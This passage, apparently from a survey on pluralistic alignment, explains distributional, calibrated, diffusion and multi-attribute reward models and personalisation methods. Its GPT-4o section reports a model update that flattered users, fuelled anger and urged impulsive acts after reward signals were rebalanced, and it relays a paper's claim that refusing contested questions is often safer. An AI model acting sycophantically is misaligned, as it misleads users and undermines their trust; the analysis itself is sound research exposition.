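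That last step can hide a conflict between attributes. Suppose every rater gives a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weight. Every helpfulness quantile is 1 and every safety quantile is 0, so every quantile of the final distribution is 0.5. That distribution has no spread, even though the response is as helpful and as unsafe as the scale allows.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, which uses the same attributes but predicts one number for each, scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that the quantile model handles conflicting labels better, but the experiment didn't test this explanation, and the gain is small. The model also wasn't trained on several people's conflicting labels for the same response, which Dorka leaves to future work. The spread therefore shows how much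 scores vary among texts that the model represents similarly. An AI system produced some of those scores, including those for five of the 19 attributes.

Dorka also trained two chatbot policies on Anthropic's prompts, one to maximise the average reward and one to maximise a cautious version of it:

utility = average of −e^(−λr) over the distribution of rewards r

A larger λ gives more weight to low rewards. With λ at 1, a response that always gets a reward of 0 has a utility of −1, while one that gets 2 half the time and −2 the other half has the same average reward but a utility of about −3.8. The cautious policy ended with higher estimates for the 5% to 25% quantiles of reward and a similar average. But the estimates came from the same reward model used to train the policy, so they don't show that people would find fewer of its responses very bad.

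### Matching the share of labellers

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of complete reward functions, with weights that add up to one, instead of a distribution for each response. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that favour A equals the share of labellers who prefer A. If 60% of labellers prefer the brisk career advice, functions with a total weight of 0.6 should score it higher.

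Write p for the share of labellers who prefer A and q for the total weight of the functions that favour it. The calibration error is

average of (q − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses

In the stress example with three responses, two functions can bring the error to zero. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the responses as the larger group of labellers does, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and matches the smaller group's ranking. Together they reproduce every majority exactly, which the single Bradley-Terry reward could not. Because each function scores every response, the set also keeps the connection between liking empathy and disliking practical advice.

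Training requires several labels for each pair but not the labellers' identities. Halpern and colleagues keep the share of votes for each response and build the set one function at a time:

1. Train a reward function so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) is close to the share of labellers who chose A.
2. For each pair, subtract the set's current prediction from the actual share.
3. Train another function on these remaining errors and add it to the set.
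4. Adjust all the weights to minimise the calibration error, then return to step 2.

Suppose the set contains one function, which favours the brisk list. It is treated as predicting that 100% of labels favour the list, but only 60% do, so the error is −0.4. This negative error pushes the next function towards the sympathetic response. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two functions would then match the labels.

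The functions need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations could produce the same split on every pair of responses. Suppose half of the labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody puts B first. If the labellers are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair still splits 50–50, but a third of labellers put B first. Halpern and colleagues accept that pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish such cases. To find out how many people would choose B from all three, a developer would have to ask labellers to rank the responses or pick the best of several.

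### The theoretical guarantees

A small set of reward functions can represent a very large population. To prove this, suppose we pick k labellers at random, as in an opinion poll, and give each one's reward function equal weight. For any pair, if a share p of the population favours A, the sample's share differs from p by an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). At least one set of k functions must do as well as this average. With 25 functions, the average squared error is at most 0.01, equivalent to a typical error of 10 percentage points, however many labellers there are.

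The proof shows that a good set exists but not how to find it, since nobody observes the labellers' complete reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with all the true shares known. This means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their step-by-step training method is therefore a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the best set.

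Another theorem limits how much weight a calibrated set can give to functions that represent extreme views. A function counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random labeller is more than β times the lowest achievable rate, plus a small margin. Outliers can have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1), and removing them makes calibration worse by a limited amount.

The theorem offers little protection against outliers where people disagree most. In MultiPref, one of the datasets Halpern and colleagues use, the average majority is 63%, so even the best reward function must disagree with at least 37% of labels. If β is 3, a function would have to disagree with more than 111% of labels to count as an outlier, which is impossible. If β is 2, the theorem allows outliers to have all the weight.

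### Tests on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight reward functions, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and measured calibration on held-back prompts. They compared each set with the best possible single reward function, which always picks the majority's choice. On a pair where the majority's share is m, this function's error is (1 − m)². On all four datasets, two to four functions were enough to achieve a lower error, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

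The comparison is strict in one way, because the imaginary single function already knows the majority's choice on every held-back pair. In another way it is very lenient. Take any reward function and its exact opposite, and give each a weight of one half. This set predicts a 50–50 split on every pair and contains no information about anyone's preferences. Its error is (m − ½)², and

(1 − m)² − (m − ½)² = ¾ − m

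The uninformative set therefore beats the best single function on any dataset where the average majority is below 75%. The last column of the table shows its average lead.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of labels | Labels per pair | Average majority | Lead of the 50–50 set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
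| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Ten reward models | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

Beating the single reward function on MultiPref is therefore weak evidence that the set of functions learned how people disagree. The Reddit result is stronger evidence because a constant 50–50 prediction would have done clearly worse there, although that dataset is small and covers only summaries.

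A Bradley-Terry model would also have been a useful comparison, since the gap between two responses' rewards predicts the size of the majority that prefers one over the other. Halpern and colleagues count only which response each function scores higher, reasoning that a policy with a weak penalty for moving away from its starting model nearly always produces that response. This describes the trained policy fairly, but it is a weaker test of whether one reward function can predict disagreement.

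To check whether the functions differed, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and had every function rank them. The rankings differed least on the Reddit data. The prompts for the other datasets came from PRISM and included controversial topics. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the top responses from five functions were all neutral but varied in length and emphasis. One was a single sentence about how some people believe the Bible's stories and others treat them as lessons. These examples, which the researchers picked by hand, suggest that the functions captured differences in style more than opposing convictions.

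### Diffusion reward models

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods are limited because they choose a family of distributions in advance. If half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4, a bell curve fitted to their scores peaks at 2, which nobody gave. Categorical distributions depend on the width of their intervals, and quantile models can produce inconsistent estimates, such as a 20% quantile below the 10% one.

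Their alternative uses diffusion, a technique also used to generate images. During training, the software adds random noise to a known reward, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy reward and a representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, producing one possible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can take any shape, including one with several separate peaks.

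The researchers trained one version on 569,000 examples with scores for the same 19 attributes as Dorka's model, and another on 273,000 comparisons. The comparisons had no scores, so the researchers assigned each chosen response a reward one point higher than the rejected one and added a Bradley-Terry loss. Only the small network needed training. Scoring a response takes about 1.6 times as long as with an ordinary reward model of the same size.

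The version with 19 attributes averaged 66.2 across six scores from five benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM and 64.1 for a quantile model. More than half of its lead over ArmoRM came from one benchmark, and a model that predicts a bell curve averaged 66.1. The best ordinary reward model in the comparison, trained on far more data, averaged 76.9. Representing a distribution didn't make the model worse at picking good responses, but better data mattered much more.

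Wang and colleagues also compared the model's predicted distributions with several people's ratings of the same responses in HelpSteer2, on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. They measured how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For helpfulness, this distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 when they used the same overall distribution for every response. The model's helpfulness predictions were also closer on the two other measures they used. For correctness, its predictions were closer on the first measure but slightly worse on the other two.

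These results show that the predictions adapt to the response, but not that diffusion is necessary. A categorical distribution with five intervals can exactly represent any pattern of ratings on a five-step scale. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a model, or a quantile model, in their comparison with human ratings.

The model predicted separate peaks more often when raters disagreed. It did so for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 56% of those whose ratings were at least two points apart, and 63% of those with both high and low ratings. But using these predictions to detect disagreement is only modestly better than guessing from the overall rate. Ratings were at least two points apart for about 53% of the responses where the model predicted separate peaks, compared with 43% of all responses.

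The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model. When Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of cases with the most uncertain decisions, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, it rose by 2.8 points on average. Researchers could also use an ordinary reward model to set aside pairs with small reward gaps, but Wang and colleagues don't report how well that would work.

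When the model had to choose a response every time, they scored each response by its mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. This improved results by less than 0.4 points in every test. They also trained chatbots with different reward models, and the one trained with the diffusion model scored best on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4.1. But they averaged the diffusion model's samples and attributes into one number before training, so the training didn't use the spread.

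### Values, ambiguity and carelessness

A model can predict exactly how labellers will divide without representing why. Suppose 60% of labels favour the brisk career advice. There are at least three possible explanations:

- 60% of labellers like brisk advice and 40% like sympathy, whatever the situation.
- All labellers would choose sympathy for someone who has just been fired and brisk advice for someone who is bored, but the prompt doesn't say which the user is, and 40% imagine someone who has been fired.
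- All labellers who read the responses prefer the brisk list, but 80% of the labels are random clicks, half of which favour each side.

A calibrated set gives sympathy a weight of 0.4 in every case, but the developer should respond differently to each, by respecting both tastes, asking the user what happened, or collecting better labels. Halpern and colleagues deliberately reproduce the observed shares instead of trying to remove noise from them. This keeps minority views from being dismissed as mistakes, but it also keeps actual mistakes in the data. Labels from people with no view, the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, would have as much influence as settled preferences.

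Gaps in what the model has learned also add to the spread. Dorka aims to capture only the variation that would remain however much data the model had, not the uncertainty that more data would reduce. The diffusion results suggest that a learned spread includes both. Its usefulness on mathematics problems is very unlikely to come from a clash of values, because the answers are right or wrong whatever people prefer.

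A developer could separate some of these causes with the checks used for ordinary labels, such as repeating questions. A wide spread can show where to spend money on these checks.

### Choosing a response from a spread

None of these models can identify which side of a disagreement a particular user is on. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method might show that people differ widely in how much they value sympathetic advice, but not that distressed users value it most. The policy therefore needs a rule for using the spread of estimated rewards.

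Halpern and colleagues assume during training that each reward function will have its own policy, and they describe three ways to use the resulting policies. The chatbot can show the user answers from all the policies or combine those answers into one. It can use the policy that best fits a preference the user has stated. Or it can pick a policy at random, in proportion to its weight, so that answers vary across many requests. The second option requires somebody to work out what each function favours, because functions trained without labellers' identities come with no descriptions. The researchers add that on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these options.

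A cautious rule doesn't require matching users to reward functions. It works well when the low end of the distribution represents serious harm, as with jailbreaks, but can fail when the low end represents a minor annoyance. In the Pell Grant example, the information is worth 20 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Even if a reward model learned these values perfectly, a rule that looked only at the low end would score the information at −1 and leave it out. Wang and colleagues' rule would also leave it out, because the mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 8.4, which gives a score of 3.2 − 0.4 × 8.4, or −0.16, compared with 0 for saying nothing. Under Dorka's formula, the policy would include the information if λ were 0.1 and omit it if λ were 1. The developer has to choose λ, because the students' preferences alone don't determine how cautious the policy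 should be.

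## Can different values be scored separately?

A distribution of rewards can show that a response is risky or divisive, but not which of its qualities is responsible. A reward vector scores each quality separately. It might give the brisk career advice 0.9 for practicality and 0.2 for warmth, and the sympathetic response 0.4 and 0.9. The scores can come from people who rate each quality or mark particular faults, or from software that checks a rule. Developers then train one reward model for each quality, or a single model with several outputs, as Dorka did with 19 attributes.

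The chatbot still has to send one response, so the developer needs a rule for choosing between vectors. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which turns each vector back into a single number.

### Marking faults instead of picking a winner

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers source passages and asked them to find faults in answers to factual questions. The workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and claims that were false or that the passages didn't support, and they noted any missing information. Marking one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. The workers agreed with one another more often about specific faults than about which answer was better.

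The researchers trained a reward model for each type of fault. The relevance model gives each clause +1 or −1, the factual model does the same for each sentence, and the completeness model gives the whole answer one score. The total reward, before the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, is

0.3 × sum of clause scores + 0.5 × sum of sentence scores + 0.3 × completeness score

Relevance and completeness have the same weight here, but an answer with ten clauses receives the relevance reward ten times and the completeness reward only once. So the weights alone don't show how much each quality matters.

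In human tests on 200 questions, the resulting policy made fewer errors of fact and relevance than one trained on ordinary comparisons. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, evaluators preferred the new policy's answer 61 times and the other policy's 49 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and called the rest ties.

The new rewards differed from the old ones by separating the types of fault and showing where each fault was. A second experiment suggests that location matters by itself. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using either one toxicity score for the whole output or a score after each sentence. On average, the toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores. Both methods scored only toxicity, so separating values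 cannot explain the difference. Some of the gain on factual questions may therefore have come from locating faults.

Separate rewards also let the researchers change the balance between qualities without collecting new labels. They trained the policy with three different weights on relevance, kept the other two weights fixed, and used the reward models to score the results.

| Weight on relevance | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged accurate | Completeness score | Average length |
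| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 75 |

Giving the relevance reward more weight produced shorter answers that left out more and got more facts wrong, probably because the policy copied less from the passages. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and the average answer length rose to 179. With a single preference label for each pair, a developer would have no direct way to adjust this balance.

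### One policy for each reward

Each row of that table required a separate training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a cheaper way to move between rewards. They trained one policy for each reward, then averaged the policies' parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns:

new parameters = (1 − λ) × parameters of policy 1 + λ × parameters of policy 2

Anyone with both policies can choose λ, between 0 and 1, after training. Averaging works because both policies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch.

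In one test, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model summarised news articles, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The researchers compared the averaged policies with policies trained separately on many different weighted sums of the rewards. They scored each method by the area between the trade-offs it achieved and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Averaging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging did better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging therefore did nearly as well with two training runs as separate training did with many.

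These scores came from the same reward models used to train the policies, so they don't show whether readers liked the summaries. Most of the other text experiments are weaker evidence about values, because their reward models all scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in architecture and training.

Rame and colleagues aim for policies on the Pareto front, where no reward can rise without another falling. If the averaged policies cover that front, then for any weighted sum of the rewards that a user wants to maximise, some value of λ gives the best policy. This guarantee doesn't apply to a user who wants both qualities to be at least adequate, although they found that averaging often improved other measures of quality too.

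### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose three responses to the request for career advice are scored for practicality and warmth. One scores (1, 0), another scores (0, 1), and a balanced one scores (0.45, 0.45). With non-negative weights a and b, their totals are a, b and 0.45(a + b). The larger of a and b is at least half of a + b, so the balanced response loses unless both weights are zero, in which case all three tie.

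Other rules can choose it:

| Rule | Practical (1, 0) | Warm (0, 1) | Balanced (0.45, 0.45) | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Practical and warm tie |
| Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Practical |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Balanced |
| At least 0.4 on both | Fails | Fails | Passes | Balanced |
| Practicality first, warmth only to break ties | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | Practical |

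The lower of the two scores is also a single number, so the problem is adding the scores, not using a scalar reward. The weighted sum can be right to reject the balanced response. A chatbot that alternated between the two extreme responses would average 0.5 on each quality, which beats 0.45. But each user receives only one of them, and someone who has just lost her job is not comforted by a warm response sent to someone else.

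In training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this result less extreme. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write any of the three responses and the weights are equal. The optimal policy then writes the balanced response 23% of the time when β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, and 0.3% of the time when β is 0.01.

Thresholds and strict priorities also have faults. A threshold of 0.4 treats 0.39 as a failure and 0.41 as a success, and the developer needs another rule for when no response passes or several do. A strict priority accepts any loss in the lower-ranked quality for the smallest gain in the higher-ranked one, so a response scoring (0.51, 0) beats one scoring (0.50, 1). This may be right when the first quality is withholding weapon instructions and the second is a friendly tone, but it makes little sense for practicality and warmth. OpenAI's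 evaluation rule for InstructGPT was less strict, because a large gain in helpfulness could sometimes outweigh a slight loss of truthfulness or harmlessness.

### Constraints before preferences

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (March 2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues describe a search assistant they built for RedNote, a large Chinese content platform. It combines many separate scores with a softer kind of threshold. Human experts score each answer against constraints such as factual grounding, safety and format before they compare answers side by side and rank them.

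The experts' judgements calibrate an automatic scoring system with two layers. The first checks nine constraints, such as whether an answer invents facts, contradicts itself or fails to say that evidence is missing. The second assesses how well the answer serves the user, including whether it addresses the question, draws on useful sources and puts the main point first. Simple rules check format and length, while a language model evaluates nearly everything else.

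Each score lies between 0 and 1. If sᵢ is the score on constraint i, the reward is

gate = exp(average of log((sᵢ + 0.01) / 1.01) over the constraints)

reward = gate × weighted average of the second-layer scores

The gate is a geometric mean, so a single low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. The constant 0.01 avoids taking the logarithm of zero and keeps training stable.

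The formula lets an answer make up for failing a constraint with a higher second-layer score, although Wu, Zhou and colleagues describe the constraints as non-negotiable. If an answer scores 0 on one of the nine constraints and 1 on the rest, the gate is (0.01/1.01)^(1/9), or 0.60. With a second-layer score of 0.9, this answer gets a reward of 0.54. An answer that satisfies every constraint but has a second-layer score of 0.5 gets only 0.50. A true threshold would have rejected the first answer. A zero would reduce the reward much more if there were fewer constraints, and with only one constraint it would cut the reward by 99%.

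To test the gate, the researchers trained another policy on a weighted sum of the same scores. They rated the results with their own scoring system, using the policy before reinforcement learning as a baseline.

| Group of scores | Baseline | Weighted sum | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding invented facts | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
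| Answering the query | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate did better on everything except basic quality. The paper says that the weighted sum had a "seesaw effect", in which performance on the constraints fell as usefulness rose. The final scores don't support that description, because the weighted sum also beat the baseline on all three groups of constraints. Its constraint scores may have fallen briefly during training, or different weights might have closed the gap with the gate.

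In a live test on RedNote, the share of sessions in which people stayed on an answer for more than five seconds rose 1.03% with the gated policy compared with the baseline, and repeat searches fell 2.81%. This comparison supports the training method as a whole but doesn't show how much the gate contributed. Staying on an answer for more than five seconds is also limited evidence that it met someone's needs.

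### Rules and rubrics

A rubric for career advice might include criteria such as suggesting a concrete next step and acknowledging the user's feelings, and a language model would check the response against each in turn. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used such checklists as rewards and influenced the RedNote system.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues compared their RedNote scoring system with a model that wrote a new rubric for each query and with one that reasoned about an answer before scoring it. On 2,800 pairs, their system agreed with people's overall preference 86% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 72% for the rubric model and 71% for the reasoning model. The rubric model was much better than the reasoning model at some narrower tasks. For example, it was 69% accurate at spotting an invented claim in the opening sentence, compared with 49% for the reasoning model and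 93% for the RedNote system.

The comparison favours the RedNote system because experts had repeatedly corrected its judges, while the rubric writer learned from a small set of expert examples. It shows that careful calibration can improve separate scores, but it is not a fair test of how good rubrics could become.

Rule-based rewards can also be combined with ordinary preferences. Rame and colleagues mention an earlier system that added a preference model's score, which represented helpfulness, to the score of a model trained to detect broken rules. Labellers make the two kinds of judgement separately, but because the scores are added, a high enough preference score can still offset a broken rule.

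### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A change to the balance of reward signals contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

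A weighted sum can produce this effect even when each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 2 points lower on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If both answers were equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the flattering answer 2% of the time under the first weights and 88% under the second.

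OpenAI doesn't say that it used such a formula, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It combined several changes and reports no test of each one's contribution, so the case doesn't establish that thumbs-up data caused the problem or that adding signals is generally a mistake. It's also not entirely clear how new the thumbs-up data were. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and says this update focused too much on short-term feedback.

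A thumbs-up also combines several values, since someone might press the button because an answer was accurate, kind or agreeable. Adding this signal to the others therefore counts some qualities twice and brings in others that the developer may not want. OpenAI did not catch the resulting sycophancy before release because none of its evaluations measured it. The standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

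### Choosing and wording the qualities

The GPT-4o case illustrates how much a developer's choice of qualities to measure matters. A reward vector that scores only accuracy, helpfulness and user satisfaction has no score for flattery, and changing the weights cannot add one. Coyne recommends a separate labelling task for each quality, with labellers, instructions and ways of combining answers that suit it.

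Narrower questions are easier to answer, but they can still be ambiguous. In the experiment by Wu, Hu and colleagues, the relevance model classified 70% of clauses correctly. All 20 of the mistakes the researchers examined concerned background information. In some cases, people had accepted the extra detail and the model rejected it. In others, people had marked closely related background as irrelevant. Background that helps a beginner may be unnecessary for an expert, so the label "irrelevant" can leave out the same context as the label "worse".

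The definition of a quality can also settle a dispute before anyone chooses a weight. RedNote's usability scores reward answers that put the main point first and avoid tangents. This is reasonable when someone asks which gate to use for a scenic area, one of the paper's examples. Applied to career advice, it would penalise the response that opens with sympathy, even if a separate score for warmth rewarded it. A developer who weighted usability and warmth equally might believe she had treated the two responses evenly, even though the definition of usability already favoured the brisk one.

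Each new quality requires more of these decisions. Wu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that defining suitable categories for a task takes a lot of manual work, and a set designed for factual questions wouldn't transfer to career advice or jokes.

### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers would object to weighting values at all. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that fundamental values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, there is no fact about how much liberty is worth a given amount of equality. But a scalar reward ranks every pair of options, so it has to impose an order that doesn't follow from the values themselves.

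If each quality is scored separately, a developer can prefer a response that is better on every quality without deciding which quality matters more. If two responses each have an advantage, the scores can leave them unranked. Spizzirri accepts that this represents values better than a single number does, but argues that it only postpones the comparison, because the system has to choose between the unranked options when it acts. It can apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, but asking every time isn't practical at scale. In his view, a higher rule such as "safety before free expression" doesn't help, because it is itself a value that people can dispute.

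His example is a content moderator that has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Deleting the forum post that blames immigrants protects some people but limits free expression, and leaving it up does the reverse. Writing principles in ordinary language doesn't remove the conflict either, because an instruction to be both helpful and harmless leaves open which should take priority when they conflict.

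The main reply is that every choice between responses already involves a trade-off. A labeller who prefers the brisk career advice gives up some warmth for practicality, even if no one writes down a weight. Coyne argues that combining judgements into one reward signal already weights the values implicitly, so the problem isn't unique to methods that score them separately.

The reply shows that developers make trade-offs even when they refuse to state them, but it doesn't show that there is a correct exchange rate between values. A single choice shows only which response the labeller picked that time. The labeller torn between sympathy and advice still has to choose whenever she is asked, but no fixed pair of weights describes her choices.

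Spizzirri goes further and calls it arbitrary to weight incommensurable values and optimise the total. This weighting is arbitrary only if a decision needs a common scale to be justified. A forum could reasonably delete threats but tolerate offensive opinions, explain publicly where it draws the line, and hear appeals, without claiming to measure safety and free expression in the same units. Two forums could draw the line in different places and both have good reasons.

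The argument also matters less for many of the scores in reward vectors. Berlin was writing about liberty and justice, whereas many of the scores in these experiments concern repetition, formatting and missing facts. Spizzirri himself thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and his strongest warnings are about autonomous systems that change the world they operate in.

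Separate scores are useful for contested values even without a common scale, because they turn a trade-off implicit in thousands of labels into an explicit weight, threshold or order of priority. If the developer publishes it, outsiders could examine it and ask, for example, why warmth counts half as much as practicality and who decided this.

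## Should a model follow each person, each group or one common rule?

Publishing the weight on warmth would let outsiders challenge it, but the same weight would still apply to users who want different things. Suppose two groups ask for career advice, one with 60% of the users and the other with 40%. The table shows how much each group benefits from three possible responses, measured on the same scale.

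| Response | Larger group | Smaller group | Average benefit | Benefit to the worse-off group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| Empathetic | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

A developer who wants to maximise the average benefit picks the practical response. A developer who prioritises the worse-off group picks the mixed response, which lowers the average by only 0.04. If the chatbot knew which group each user belonged to, it could give practical advice to one group and empathy to the other, and the average benefit would be 0.96.

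Tailoring depends on placing people in the right group. If the chatbot misplaces a share e of each group's members, the average benefit is 0.96 − 0.8e, which is higher than with the practical response as long as e is below 40%. The smaller group benefits more from tailoring than from the mixed response only if e is below 37.5%.

### Inferring preferences from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give the reward model an extra input that represents the user. This input, z, is a list of numbers that nobody observes directly, which statisticians call a latent variable. A network called an encoder reads several comparisons by one person and estimates a probability distribution for her z. The reward model then uses z to predict her other choices:

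P(A preferred to B, given z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average log-probability of her choices − KL(encoder's distribution ‖ default distribution)

The KL term discourages the encoder from moving z away from a fixed default unless that improves the predictions. The training data must show which labels came from the same person, but the method doesn't need that person's age, gender or nationality.

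In an idealised calculation, a few answers could be enough to identify which kind of response a user prefers. Suppose 60% of users prefer practical advice, 40% prefer empathy, and each user picks the kind they prefer in 80% of comparisons. If a new user picks empathy once, the chance that they prefer it rises from 40% to 73%. After three such picks, it is 98%. A chatbot that asked each user three questions and followed the majority of their answers would identify the preferences of 90% of users correctly, giving an average benefit of 0.88 in the opening example.

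Poddar and colleagues found no large, realistic dataset of people with opposed preferences, so they invented users. In one test, two users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but ranked the middle two differently. The other tests used a public dataset of responses scored on several qualities, and each invented user always chose the response with the higher score on one quality. The table gives the share of choices that reward models based on GPT-2 predicted correctly.

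| Test | Bradley-Terry | Distributional preference learning | With z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two users, disputed pets only | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two users, helpfulness or honesty | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Four users, one quality each | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The ordinary model scored 50% on the second test because the researchers kept only pairs on which the two users disagreed, and a model that doesn't know who is asking must get half of those wrong. When they included the pets on which the users agreed, the ordinary model reached 95%. The tests show that a few choices can reveal a user's type, but they exaggerate how much personalisation would help people who agree on most things.

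The method tolerated some careless answers. It still beat the other models when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers used to infer z, but did no better than Bradley-Terry when they reversed half. In simulated robot tasks, having software choose the most informative questions roughly halved the number needed. The researchers trained robots on the personalised rewards, but in the language experiments they tested only the reward models.

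If z is inferred from a person's old answers, it may also reflect a temporary state rather than a lasting preference. If the worker under acute stress answered the questions on a bad day, the chatbot could still be sending her sympathy a month later, when she wanted a list.

### Helping people state their values

Someone who hasn't yet worked out what she wants may need more than a set of comparisons. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used GPT-3.5 to guide people through a dialogue:

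1. The person considers a value, such as respect, and explains how it applies to several varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour.
2. The language model guesses which features she relied on and suggests others.
3. She responds, and can revise her explanations if she has changed her mind.
4. The software asks her about the new example on which the language model is least certain.
5. The language model reads the whole conversation and judges new examples on her behalf. Its verdict is the reward.

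In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could hurt someone. The researchers compared the reflective dialogue with the same kind of language-model judge used without it, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples per person. The table shows how often each method matched a person's own judgements. The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing scores 50%.

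| Method | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model with the dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| A separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

People disagreed more about respect (Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the dilemmas (0.46). A single network trained on everyone's answers was useless for respect, even though it had 21 times as much data as each individual network, but it did much better than the dialogue on the dilemmas. Personalisation is therefore most useful where people differ, and pooling their answers can be better where they mostly agree.

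The dialogue needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but it took longer than labelling 50 scenarios. It took about 16 minutes on average in the first study, compared with 14 for labelling, and 18 minutes in the second, compared with 12.

Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so if it changed their minds, the judge with access to it had an advantage over the one without. Several people said the software's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The accuracy figures can't show whether these people had discovered what they already valued or the software had led them to a new view.

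### Learning from an anonymous crowd

Many datasets don't record which labels came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, propose a way to personalise robots using such data. Their software represents each clip of behaviour as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected clip's numbers from the chosen clip's. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which these differences vary. One direction might separate people who want a robot to open the microwave from those who want it to move the kettle. The software keeps each direction and its opposite, because a user could want either.

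A new user compares some clips, and the software gives each direction the weight

geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to her answers / sum of these means over all directions

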